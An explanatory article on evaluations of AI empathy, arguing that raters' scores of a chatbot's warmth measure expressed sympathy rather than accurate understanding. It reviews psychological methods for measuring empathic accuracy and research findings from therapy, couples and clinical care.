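# Expressed sympathy and accurate understanding in evaluations of AI empathy

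## What empathy evaluations might be measuring

Empathy covers many of the ways people respond to what someone else feels. An empathy evaluation of an AI system tests how well a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns to produce text from vast amounts of human writing) responds in those ways. Researchers usually take a message from someone with a problem, collect one reply from a model and one from a person, and ask readers to score each reply for empathy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

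*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent work and concludes that readers tend to give the model's text the higher score. It is less clear what they are scoring. A reader can judge that a reply sounds kind without knowing what the writer of the original message felt, and most researchers never asked that writer. It therefore remains an open question whether a model that sounds empathetic has understood the person it is answering, and how to test understanding separately from warm language.

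### Five things that share a name

The psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science that "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." Davis and his coauthors warn of a "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. Ordinary people disagree about the word as much as researchers do, according to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Twenty raters who answer "how empathic is this reply?" may therefore be answering several different questions. People use "empathy" to mean at least five things. Below, the target is the person whose state is in question, and the perceiver is the person or model trying to understand it.

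One part of empathy is sharing a feeling, which Zaki and Ochsner (2016), in *Empathy*, call experience sharing. The perceiver takes on the target's bodily and emotional state. Infants show distress in their first week at the sound of another infant's crying, but not at a recording of their own. A text evaluation cannot observe experience sharing in a model. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) tried to measure it by giving small and large language models standard psychological tests, and the models scored below human participants on affective empathy, the part that covers sharing. But a model can produce a sentence about a feeling whatever is or isn't happening inside it, so neither a high score nor a low one would show whether it shares feelings.

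*Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) describes caring about a person as feeling *for* them, as distinct from sharing their feelings, which is feeling *as* they feel. We can be concerned for an unconscious accident victim, for example, who may have no feelings to share. Concern also doesn't depend on likeness. In one of Batson's experiments, undergraduate women read about Kayla, who was recovering from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a fellow student, a small child, a dog or a puppy. The women reported the least concern for the student, who was the most like them (4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child). Caring is a motive, and psychologists look for motives in what people do. In another experiment that Batson cites, people who felt concern helped *less* when the help could do harm later. An evaluator can't run such a test on a single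 chatbot reply, and sees, at most, words that a caring person might also have written.

Understanding the target's state means inferring what the person thinks or feels from their words, their behavior and the situation. Empathic accuracy is how closely that inference matches what the target reports, and psychologists have methods for measuring it. People can understand a feeling without sharing it or being concerned about the person who has it. Zaki and Ochsner note that people with psychopathy can often tell what others feel but do not share it. They also note that many autistic people have trouble with the inference but show typical distress and concern when someone suffers. Batson gives the example of a skilled negotiator who understands an opponent's state and uses that to beat them.

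A text evaluation can observe a model's understanding only if the model states an inference and the evaluator has the target's own account to compare it with. Detecting unstated inferences requires other tools. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, while it read short descriptions of emotional situations. A simple classifier using that activity picked the right one of ten emotion labels 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a classifier using only the words of the description and 10% for guessing. In 77% of 200 test cases, the trace of the emotion was weaker in the model's reply than in the user's message. This is not evidence that the model misread the user, since a good reply to a furious person need not sound furious. Telling "furious" from "lonely" also takes much less understanding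 than knowing why a particular person is furious.

Expressed sympathy consists of words that convey concern, comfort or validation (telling someone that their feelings are understandable or legitimate), whether or not the writer has understood the person. This is what a text evaluation can observe best, because it consists entirely of words. Even among people, the words are only loosely related to how empathic the speaker believes they are. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), 968 participants reflected on how empathically they had just communicated. Their self-reports explained less than 3% of the variation in the scores that an AI judge, a language model standing in for human raters, gave their writing.

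Finally, evaluations might measure perceived empathy, which is how empathetic a reply seems to whoever rates it. The rater may be the recipient, whose sense of being understood, validated and valued is known as feeling heard. More often, the rater is a proxy who scores a reply written to someone else. Perceived empathy is easy to measure, but it depends on the reader as well as the reply. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) quotes a view from therapy that "the sole judge of empathy is the receiver", which would rule out proxy raters.

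Psychotherapy researchers faced this problem decades before chatbots. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) split empathy into three phases: the listener's inner response, the attempt to convey it, and the other person's awareness of being understood. Barrett-Lennard expected "considerable slippage" between them. *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) cited evidence that outside judges' ratings of therapists' empathy usually correlated only weakly, and sometimes not at all, with clients' own reports of being understood. Barrett-Lennard also did not count merely mirroring back someone's words, "with manner of concern", as expressing empathy, because no inner understanding lies behind the words. Someone reading only a transcript, whether of a therapist or a chatbot, could not tell whether that understanding was present.

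### One message, four replies

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she got the promotion, that everyone is thrilled, and that she guesses she should be too. If asked, she would explain that she is sad because the promotion takes her away from work she loves. She has no doubt that she can do the new job.

Here are four replies she might get. Two read her correctly and two do not.

| | Right about her | Wrong about her |
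|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | Congratulations, and I'm glad you told me. It can hurt to leave work you love, even when everyone is cheering. That sadness makes sense. | Congratulations, and I'm glad you told me. It can be scary to take a step up, even when everyone is cheering. That self-doubt makes sense. |
| **Plain** | You may be sad about leaving your current work. | You may doubt that you can do the new job. |

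The user could tell at once which of the two warm replies was accurate, but a proxy rater could not reliably do so. Both replies congratulate her, validate a feeling, and respond to the hint that something is off. Her message fits either reading because it mentions neither her old work nor any self-doubt. If a second user sent the same message but was afraid of failing, the reply that was right for the first user would be wrong for the second, and vice versa. The proxy rater would see the same text and have no reason to change any score.

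Even an experienced rater will misjudge some people from the message alone. Suppose that of every 100 people who would send this message, 60 doubt themselves and 40 are sad about leaving their old work. A rater who knows those odds and always marks the self-doubt reply as accurate will be wrong about 40 of the 100 people, and no rater who sees only the message can expect to do better.

Raters do catch some misreadings. A careful reader would mark down a reply that opened with "You must be over the moon!" because it would ignore half of what she wrote. Raters miss the misreadings that her message doesn't rule out, and knowing the particular person helps to avoid those. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction between warmth and accuracy. A reply can identify the feeling without any warmth, or sound supportive and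 misread the situation. According to the book, researchers increasingly score the two separately.

Evaluations can easily confuse expressed sympathy with accurate understanding. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral, all long since replaced, on Reddit posts about work, parenting and relationships. For one comparison, the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to write replies at a very low and a very high level "in terms of empathic accuracy". Raters then scored how appropriate and how empathic each reply was, but not how accurate. One post came from someone who wanted to comfort a heartbroken colleague, and the model's low-accuracy reply began, "Hey, breakups are tough, but she'll get over it." That reply is cold but gets the situation right, so the model reduced warmth when it was told to reduce accuracy.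 Lee and colleagues are careful to make claims only about perceived empathy, which is what they measured and what their title says.

### Why the difference matters, and what warmth is worth

A chatbot's advice depends on how it interprets the user's situation. If it reads the promoted user as lacking confidence, it would probably offer tips for new managers or list her strengths. But she may need help deciding whether to take the job at all, and even excellent tips could push her toward the wrong decision.

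A reply that validates someone's exhaustion but misses that they are thinking of suicide has failed at what matters most, however gentle it sounds. In English-language tests reported in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models' accuracy at recognizing how serious a crisis was ranged from 42% for Qwen3-235B to 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Desmond Ong, lead author on *AI-Generated Empathy*, warned in the Association for Psychological Science article that validating language in the wrong context could be very harmful.

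Expressed empathy may also affect trust. Schaich Borg and Read point out that an empathetic answer to a medical question may make a patient more likely to follow its advice. That is good if the advice fits the patient. But warmth can have this effect whether or not the advice is based on an accurate understanding of the patient, and a patient who takes kindness as a sign of understanding has little reason to double-check.

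Expressed sympathy can still be useful. The same article describes people on medical forums who got abrupt answers and became too afraid or ashamed to ask for more help. A service that answers such questions does good by using a kind tone that keeps people asking, even if nobody has understood how they feel. Schaich Borg and Read also argue that concern based on a mistake can be enough for some purposes, since most people would still give credit to a friend who tried to comfort them for a sadness they did not feel. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, goes further and proposes that AI expressions of empathy, which it regards as simulated, could improve human welfare. Understanding alone may not help the other person. Barrett-Lennard observed that silent empathy can have no direct effect on them, and even a correct reply can be too plain. The promoted user in the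 table might find the correct reply curt enough to end the conversation, while the warm but mistaken one might get her to write back and explain what is really wrong.

So a high score for warmth is worth having. It just isn't a score for understanding.

### Reading the size of a gap

Researchers use different rating scales, so they often report a standardized difference: the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.

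d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages, and s is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from its average. When the groups are the same size but differ in spread, researchers usually combine their standard deviations as s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2). The general name for this measure is the standardized mean difference (SMD). Cohen's d is the basic version, and Hedges' g adds a small correction for small samples.

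Suppose a model's replies average 4.0 on a five-point empathy scale, human replies average 3.5, and the standard deviation is 1.0. Then d is 0.5, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the average model reply scores higher than about 69% of the human ones. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead, d would be 1.0 and the figure would rise to 84%. A 2023 study compared GPT-3.5 with physicians answering questions on Reddit and found a gap of 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Lee and colleagues estimated d for that study at about 1.6, which is very large by the standards of psychology.

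A standardized difference reflects only what the raters scored. In the earlier example, 100 people send the promotion message, and 60 of them doubt themselves. Model A sends everyone the warm reply about self-doubt, and Model B sends everyone the plain one, so both are right about the same 60 people. If proxy raters give the warm reply an average of 4.2 and the plain one 3.2, with a standard deviation of 1.0, Model A leads by d = 1.0 in perceived empathy, although the two models are equally accurate. A model that read 80 of the 100 people correctly but wrote as plainly as Model B would probably trail Model A in perceived empathy by about as much.

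## How psychologists measure accurate understanding

In the promotion example, both models correctly inferred what 60 of the 100 people felt. To work out that figure, someone would need more than the messages and replies. They would have to ask the 100 people what they felt and compare the answers with each model's inferences. Psychologists have made this kind of comparison with human perceivers since about 1990, and their methods could also work on a language model.

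### Guessing thoughts at marked moments

The best-known method comes from the social psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers film two people talking, or one person answering questions.
2. The target watches the recording. It stops at certain moments, and at each stop the target writes down what they were thinking and feeling at that point. Some researchers let the target choose the stops, and others use fixed intervals.
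3. The perceiver watches the same recording with the same stops and writes a guess for each one, without seeing the target's notes.
4. Independent judges compare each guess with the target's note. They give 0 points if the content is essentially different, 1 if it is similar but not the same, and 2 if it is essentially the same.

The perceiver can be the other person in the conversation or a stranger who sees only the recording. Two people in a conversation can also each report their own thoughts and guess the other's.

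Researchers turn the points into a percentage:

accuracy = 100 × points earned / (2 × number of guesses)

Each guess can earn up to 2 points, so ten guesses that earn 7 points in total score 7/20, or 35%. If there are several judges, researchers first average their points for each guess. *The Role of Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Spouses' Support Interactions* used five judges. A score of 35% can come from seven vague guesses worth 1 point each, or from three exact guesses and one vague one, so it doesn't mean that the perceiver was right 35% of the time.

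Suppose researchers film the promoted user telling a friend her news, and at one stop she writes that she is sad to be giving up work she loves. The guess "she'll miss her old job" would probably earn 2 points, "she has mixed feelings about this" 1 point, and "she's afraid she can't do the new job" none. Judges score only the content of a guess, so kind wording doesn't raise a perceiver's score. This makes the method useful for separating understanding from expressed sympathy.

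Some researchers now avoid the term "empathic accuracy" because it suggests that accurate perceivers are also caring. Hodges and colleagues prefer "thought-feeling accuracy", and others use "inferential accuracy", as in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*.

### How well people do

People guess others' thoughts and feelings less accurately than most of us would expect. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues showed 161 students interviews with 14 women who had recently had their first baby. Each student watched about 12 of the women and guessed four thoughts or feelings for each. The average score was 24%.

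Long-term partners can score just as low. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues (2016) filmed 155 couples in Belgium, together for an average of 12 years, as they discussed a source of conflict for 11 minutes. The recording stopped every 90 seconds, and each partner typed their own thought and feeling and then guessed the other's. Men averaged 20% for thoughts and 21% for feelings, and women averaged 19% and 22%. The highest individual score was 68%.

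The tasks were too different for these figures to show that strangers read people better than spouses do. A new mother in an interview is trying to explain her experience, whereas someone in an argument may be hiding what they think. Partners may also prefer not to know each other's thoughts. Hinnekens and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people became less accurate when their partner's thoughts could have threatened the relationship.

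Comparing perceivers fairly requires giving them the same kind of task. Thomas and Fletcher (2003), in *Mind-Reading Accuracy in Intimate Relationships*, studied 50 dating couples, along with friends of the partners and strangers, and found that perceivers who knew the target better were more accurate. Lewis and colleagues describe an earlier study in which male friends read each other better than male strangers did. The friends did better because they knew more about each other's lives and could follow a passing reference to another place or time, not because their personalities were similar.

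Lewis and colleagues also found that differences between the students accounted for about 7% of the variation in the guesses' scores, differences between the mothers for almost none, and differences between individual thoughts for 19%. Someone taking a test with only a few thoughts could therefore score high or low simply because those thoughts were easy or hard to guess.

### Following a feeling from moment to moment

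The other main method tracks how positive or negative the target felt, rather than the content of their thoughts. In *It Takes Two*, Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008) filmed people talking about the best and worst life events they were willing to describe. Each target then watched the recording and moved a slider between 1 (extremely negative) and 9 (extremely positive) to show how they had felt at each moment. Later, 33 perceivers each watched 20 clips and used the same kind of slider to show how they thought the target felt.

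The researchers averaged the ratings over five-second periods and correlated each perceiver's series with the target's. A correlation of 1 means the two series rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one falls whenever the other rises. Feelings usually change gradually, so two unrelated series can drift in the same direction by chance. To reduce this problem, the researchers removed the part of each rating that could be predicted from the previous one before correlating the series.

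The average correlation was 0.47, but individual results ranged from −0.82 to 0.99. Perceivers who described themselves as sharing other people's emotions were hardly more accurate than the rest, with a correlation of 0.04 between that trait and accuracy. Accuracy depended more on whether the target was someone who shows their feelings, though perceivers still averaged 0.34 for the least expressive quarter of targets. Self-described empathy did predict accuracy when the targets were very expressive.

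A correlation can be high even if the perceiver is wrong about how good or bad the target feels overall. If a perceiver rated every moment two points too high, their ratings would still correlate perfectly with the target's. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* therefore recommends measuring how well judgments follow the target's state separately from whether they tend to be too high or too low.

A single scale from negative to positive also cannot distinguish one unpleasant feeling from another. A perceiver who rated the promoted user as mildly unhappy would be right whether the user was sad about leaving her work or afraid of failing. Hodges and colleagues know of only one study that used both methods, and the two sets of scores were uncorrelated. So the jingle fallacy applies to "empathic accuracy" too, and a reader needs to know which method produced a score.

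Neither method requires the perceiver to be good at reading faces. According to Hodges and colleagues, people guessing a target's thoughts and feelings rely more on what the target says than on nonverbal cues. They also report that, in the few studies that checked, perceivers' accuracy was unrelated to their scores on common tests of reading nonverbal cues. This makes Ickes's method easier to adapt to a system that sees only text.

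### What a raw match can hide

A perceiver may match the target's report well without understanding that particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* describes an early empathy test that asked people to predict how others would rate their own traits. Someone who correctly believed that Harvard graduates are self-confident could score well when predicting a Harvard graduate's ratings without considering that person as an individual.

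In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach showed that a single accuracy score mixes several kinds of accuracy. Suppose a perceiver guesses how strongly each of several targets feels each of several emotions. Every rating is the sum of four parts:

rating = overall level + target effect + emotion effect + remainder

The overall level is the average of all the ratings. The target effect is how far one target's average is above or below that level, and the emotion effect is how far one emotion's average across all targets is above or below it. The remainder is what these three don't explain, such as a target being angrier than you would expect from how emotional she is and how angry people in the group are.

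Cronbach proposed splitting the targets' own reports in the same way and comparing them with the guesses part by part. Matching the overall level is elevation, which a perceiver can achieve just by using the scale as the targets do. Knowing which targets have stronger feelings in general is differential elevation. Matching the emotion effects is stereotype accuracy, or being right about a person by guessing what most people in that situation would feel. Matching the remainders is differential accuracy. If the perceiver has rated every target on every emotion, the average squared error equals the sum of the errors on these four parts. A perceiver can therefore have a good total score and still be poor at telling people apart.

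Distinctive accuracy, a closely related idea, means being right about how a person differs from most people in the same situation. An example shows how to separate it from stereotype accuracy. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her partner has left her, and she rates six emotions from 0 to 10 according to how she feels. The typical profile is the average rating for each emotion from many people in the same situation.

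| | Sadness | Anger | Fear | Shame | Relief | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own report | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Typical profile | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Personal estimate | 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Most people in her position are mainly sad and afraid, but she is mainly angry and ashamed. A perceiver who ignored her message and submitted the typical profile would still get a correlation of about 0.37 with her report. Nearly all of that comes from knowing that people in this situation feel no joy. The correlation over the other five emotions is about −0.11. An evaluator could raise everyone's score by adding more emotions that nobody in the situation would feel.

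The personal estimate correlates about 0.95 with her report. To see whether it captures what is distinctive about her, we can subtract the typical profile from both. Her differences from the typical person are −6, +3, −2, +3, +2 and 0, and the estimated differences are −5, +2, −1, +2, +1 and 0. The two sets of differences correlate at about 0.99. The perceiver saw that she was much less sad and more angry than most people, and only slightly underestimated how unusual she was. If the perceiver had submitted the typical profile instead, every estimated difference would be zero, which would give no information about how she differs from other people.

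Subtraction can mislead, though. Suppose a lazy perceiver gives every emotion a 4. After subtracting the typical profile, this flat estimate correlates about 0.59 with the user's differences, although it contains no information about her. The correlation appears because we subtracted the same numbers from both sides. We can avoid the problem with a regression, which finds the values of a, b and c that bring this formula as close as possible to the perceiver's estimate:

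a + b × typical profile + c × (user's report − typical profile)

Here c measures how much the estimate reflects the user's differences from the typical profile. It is 0 if the estimate reflects none of these differences and 1 if it reflects them fully. The table also includes a timid estimate, which differs only slightly from the typical profile.

| Estimate | Raw correlation | Correlation after subtraction | c | Average error |
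|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical: 8, 5, 7, 4, 1, 0 | 0.37 | none | 0 | 2.7 |
| Flat: 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | none | 0.59 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Timid: 7, 6, 7, 5, 1, 0 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| Personal: 3, 7, 6, 6, 2, 0 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

The timid estimate scores very well after subtraction because a correlation depends on whether the differences go in the right direction, not on how large they are. But the estimate still puts the user's sadness at 7 when she reported 2, and its c of 0.25 reflects that. With only six emotions, any of these numbers could be due to chance for a single user, so a real test would need many users.

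Researchers can't subtract a typical profile from thoughts written in a person's own words, so Lewis and colleagues had judges also compare students' guesses with the wrong thoughts. The guesses scored an average of 24% against the correct thought, 20% against a different thought from the same mother, and 17% against a thought from a different mother. Guesses compared with the wrong woman's thoughts therefore still received about two thirds of the real score. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the students' accuracy was mostly stereotype accuracy.

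The stereotype was useful, however. When a mother's thought was typical of new mothers, such as being exhausted and short of time, the researchers' statistical model predicted a score of about 35% for a stereotypical guess and 18% for an unusual one. For less typical thoughts, such as grieving for the person she was before the baby, the scores were about 25% and 21%. General knowledge is a sensible place to start with a stranger, but a perceiver can't use it to tell which strangers don't fit the stereotype.

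### Imagining and asking

Across 25 experiments, *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) found that people told to imagine being another person judged that person slightly less accurately than people given no such instruction, with a standardized difference of −0.23. The tasks included recognizing emotions in faces, spotting fake smiles and lies, and predicting a partner's preferences. In a separate survey, 68% of people expected that imagining being the other person would help.

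Imagining another person's perspective did sometimes make people less self-centered, but less self-centered judgments aren't necessarily more accurate. Eyal and colleagues mention an older study in which married people would have predicted their spouse's preferences better by giving their own, because couples tend to agree. If researchers test only topics on which people disagree, anyone who stops assuming agreement will score higher, even without learning anything about the other person.

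In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements. Some could use any strategy, and some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about either half or all of the statements. The partners answered aloud without giving numbers, so the predictors still had to work out the ratings.

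| What the predictor did | Average correlation with partner's ratings | Exact ratings out of 20 | Exact ratings the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 0.65–0.66 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People unsurprisingly predict an answer better after hearing most of it, and opinions are easier to put into words than many feelings. When people asked about half the statements, their accuracy improved only on those statements, which the researchers had chosen to be unrelated to one another. More surprisingly, people couldn't tell how much asking had helped. Every group greatly overestimated its accuracy, and people who had asked were about as confident as people who had only imagined. People's feeling that they have understood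 someone is therefore poor evidence that they have.

Eyal and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people guessed how someone felt about a series of images. They were far more accurate when they could see the image than when they watched the person's face, but they overestimated how well they could read the face. People who see the image can guess how most others would react, so much of that advantage may have been stereotype accuracy. Learning how one person differs from most usually requires information from that person.

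### Is self-report a fair standard?

Both methods treat the target's own account as the correct answer. Eyal and colleagues accept that self-reports can be inaccurate, for instance when people try to explain their own mental processes. The promoted user might say she is sad to leave the work when she is really sad to leave her colleagues. Eyal and colleagues still argue that people's reports of their conscious beliefs, emotions and attitudes are consistently the best predictors of what they do. They also point out that a perceiver is usually trying to understand someone's conscious experience, whether or not that experience reflects reality correctly. This is a good defense of asking people what they feel, but a weaker one when the test also scores guesses about why they feel it.

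People may also know what they feel but decide not to write it down. In the couples study, partners typed their answers in separate locations but knew that researchers would have them. Someone might be unwilling to admit to contempt for a spouse or regret about having a baby. If people replace such feelings with more acceptable ones, their reports become more alike, and a perceiver who guesses the conventional feeling gets undeserved credit, while one who noticed the contempt gets no points. Anonymous, private answers reduce this problem, and Eyal and colleagues advise putting people in a situation where they can answer honestly before asking them.

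Forgetting is easier to reduce. Targets usually report their thoughts soon after the conversation, using the recording as a reminder. Hinnekens and colleagues asked partners to base each answer on the 10 seconds before each point where the recording stopped, and let them replay those seconds. However, a recording can also prompt thoughts that the person didn't have during the conversation, and replaying it would not prevent that.

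If the errors in self-reports are random, they lower everyone's scores without favoring any perceiver. We can estimate how much they matter from the reports' reliability, which is how consistent they are when the same people rate the same moments again. Even a perfect perceiver could expect a correlation no higher than the square root of that reliability. If the reliability is 0.8, the limit is about 0.89, so a perceiver who scores 0.6 is about 0.29 below the best possible result, rather than 0.4 below.

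The alternatives to self-report also have problems. Researchers measuring a personality trait can ask the person's friends and relatives as well as the person. But Hodges and colleagues argue that the standard for a passing thought more or less has to come from the person who had it. Some researchers have instead decided the right answer themselves. Eyal and colleagues criticize a 2013 experiment that defined accuracy as agreement with the researchers' own assessment of imaginary people. Such an answer key is only a proxy rater's opinion, and the promotion example shows how a careful proxy can be wrong.

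Self-report is the best standard available for most feelings, but scoring against it measures agreement with what people say about themselves, and a helper sometimes needs to know something else. If a user is in danger and insists that she is fine, a perceiver who believes her will score higher than one who recognizes that she isn't.

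## Feeling understood and being understood among people

Research on therapy, marriage and hospital care suggests that asking people "Did you feel understood?" is a poor test of whether someone read them correctly, even when both parties are human. If so, researchers who want to measure accuracy still need to do the slower work of scoring guesses against the target's own notes.

### Therapists and their clients

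The largest body of evidence comes from psychotherapy. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and how well the client did. If both follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients whose therapists were in the upper half for empathy would also be in the upper half for improvement, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The results varied considerably between samples.

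"Empathy" here covered both ratings of the therapist's empathy, made by clients, outside observers or the therapists themselves, and tests of how accurately the therapist understood the client. All three kinds of rating predicted outcome better than the accuracy tests. Clients' ratings were the best predictor, according to an article on the mental health website Mad in America. The article also quotes the 2018 paper's conclusion that there is "no evidence" that accurately predicting clients' views of themselves or their problems is effective.

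How much that result counts against accuracy depends on what the therapists had to predict. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues explain in a 2011 chapter that a therapist in these tests typically filled in a personality scale or a list of symptoms as they thought the client would, and researchers compared the therapist's answers with the client's. A therapist could do badly at this and still follow what a client meant from one moment to the next. Ickes's method, in which perceivers guess what a target was thinking at marked points in a recording, is a better test of that ability. As of 2011, nobody had used it to study how clients fared after therapy.

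The chapter also gives reasons to be careful with clients' ratings. On Barrett-Lennard's questionnaire, the most widely used, clients' empathy scores correlated 0.62 with their scores for the therapist's genuineness and 0.53 with their scores for how much the therapist valued them. A client who likes her therapist may give high marks for everything. Therapists who were better at predicting clients' answers got only slightly higher empathy ratings, if any.

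One of the chapter's cases shows that a client can feel understood while the therapist misses something important. Mark, a 30-year-old would-be actor, came to therapy with severe anxiety. In the first session he said that he had lost control of himself, and the therapist replied that it was as if he didn't even know himself anymore. "Yes! That's it," he said. But Mark also kept suggesting that his early relationship with his parents had something to do with his problems, and at first the therapist didn't take this seriously. When the therapist finally did, Mark realized how neglected he had felt as a child, which the chapter describes as a breakthrough. Mark would probably have given the therapist a high empathy rating after the first session, and that would have been fair given what the therapist had understood, but it would not have shown what the therapist was missing.

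More recent studies have tested therapists on their clients' feelings rather than on the clients' questionnaire answers. *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues, 2019) studied 93 clients and 62 therapists. After each session, clients rated the emotions they had felt, and therapists rated what they thought the clients had felt. The therapists tracked their clients' emotions well, especially the negative ones, but tended to think clients felt worse than they did. When a therapist misjudged a client's positive emotions, the client reported more symptoms before the next session.

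*Is Empathic Accuracy Enough?* (2023) took a similar approach with 81 clients and 50 therapists. Clients rated sessions higher when therapists had read their negative emotions accurately. The strength of that link depended on how often the therapist used exploratory techniques, which suggests that accuracy helps only if the therapist acts on it. Findings from the two papers differ on whether accuracy matters more for positive or negative emotions, but the outcomes they measured also differed. Both papers' results are more favorable to accuracy than those of the older tests.

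Sounding as if one understands may do little by itself. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) combined 43 samples with 2,710 clients to study empathic reflections, statements in which therapists try to convey their understanding of what a client has said. Whether or how often therapists made these statements had virtually no relation to how well the session or treatment went. Researchers in the original studies had counted reflections without checking whether they were correct or well delivered. In one unsuccessful example, a therapist guessed wrongly about a client's self-criticism and missed signs that the client was about to disagree, which caused a small rift. Elliott and colleagues argue that therapists need to adjust their understanding when a client corrects it, which can't be measured by counting reflections.

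### Couples

Research on couples has made more use of Ickes's method. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Sened and colleagues combined 21 studies that used it, with 2,739 participants. The correlation between accuracy and relationship satisfaction was 0.13. By the same calculation, about 54% of the more accurate half would be in the more satisfied half. The correlation was 0.17 for negative emotions and 0.07 for positive ones, though the correlation for positive emotions could be due to chance. It made no difference whether the researchers looked at the satisfaction of the partner who guessed or the partner whose feelings were guessed. An earlier meta-analysis by Fletcher and Kerr (2010), which included many other kinds of accuracy, found a correlation of 0.03.

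None of this shows whether partners who understand each other accurately also make each other feel understood. *Investigating the Role of Two Types of Understanding in Relationship Well-Being* (Pollmann and Finkenauer, 2009) measured both kinds of understanding in 199 newlywed couples in the Netherlands. Each partner rated statements such as "My partner understands me well." They then answered questions about the other's personality, which of 12 restaurant dishes the other would order, how readily the other forgave them, and what the other had done in the past week. The researchers compared these answers with the other partner's own.

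The couples knew each other reasonably well, and on average were right about 8.9 of the 12 dishes. But people whose partners knew them better didn't feel better understood. For the seven measures of knowledge, the correlations with feeling understood ranged from −0.08 to 0.08. People who felt they understood their partner expected to have answered more of the questions correctly, but they hadn't.

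People who felt understood by their partner, and felt that they understood their partner, tended to have happier relationships. Together with the partner's claim to understand them, these feelings explained 23–28% of the variation in intimacy, trust and how well the couple got along. Nine months later, they still explained 6–8% after controlling for how happy the relationship was at the start. Actual knowledge of the partner explained at most 4%, and usually nothing.

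Accuracy may still matter in a marriage. Pollmann and Finkenauer point out that they didn't measure empathic accuracy, which might be closer to what people mean by being understood. Knowing that your wife would order the fried shrimp is very different from knowing why she went quiet at dinner. Some of what the researchers counted as knowledge may also have been stereotype accuracy, since anyone can guess that a person will describe themselves as helpful.

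Accuracy may also have a weak overall link with satisfaction because it helps some couples and hurts others, and these effects partly cancel out in the average. Pollmann and Finkenauer describe earlier work in which partners felt less close the more accurately they inferred each other's negative thoughts about the relationship. They also report that Thomas and Fletcher found that accuracy in dating couples went with more satisfaction in longer relationships, but with less in those under 11 months. Le and colleagues (2020), in *The distinct effects of empathic accuracy for appeasement and dominance emotions*, expected the effects of accuracy to depend on the emotion being read when one partner asks the other to change. Noticing embarrassment, for instance, might affect the relationship differently from noticing anger.

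### Patients and clinicians

Doctors and patients can judge the same conversation very differently. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* (Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues, 2020) examined 41 consultations between women with incurable breast cancer and their oncologists at two Dutch hospitals. Afterward, both rated how much empathy the oncologist had shown, from 0 to 100. Patients gave an average of 85, while oncologists gave themselves an average of 62. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was about 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few consultations.

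Patients who rated their oncologist as more empathic were less anxious and distressed after the consultation, and more satisfied with how the oncologist had communicated. For every 10 points higher they rated the empathy, their satisfaction was about half a point higher on a ten-point scale. The oncologists' ratings didn't predict any of these outcomes. But patients rated both the empathy and the outcomes, usually in the same questionnaire, so a patient who felt hopeful that day might have given more positive answers throughout.

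Both sets of ratings measure perceptions rather than accuracy. Patients had already rated their own anxiety from 0 to 100, so the researchers could have tested accuracy just by asking each oncologist to guess the patient's rating.

Perceived empathy can also change when understanding probably hasn't. In *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, Nyman, Noromies and colleagues (2025) interviewed 75 students by video about their well-being. In two of the three groups, the interviewer could give only six prepared answers, chosen by the same rules. One group spoke to the interviewer live. The other saw recordings of the same person, who listened out of sight and picked which clip to play. This second group believed the call was live, but still rated the interviewer as less empathic than the live group did. However, a live interviewer can nod or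 smile at the right moment, so the students may have been responding to real signs of attention.

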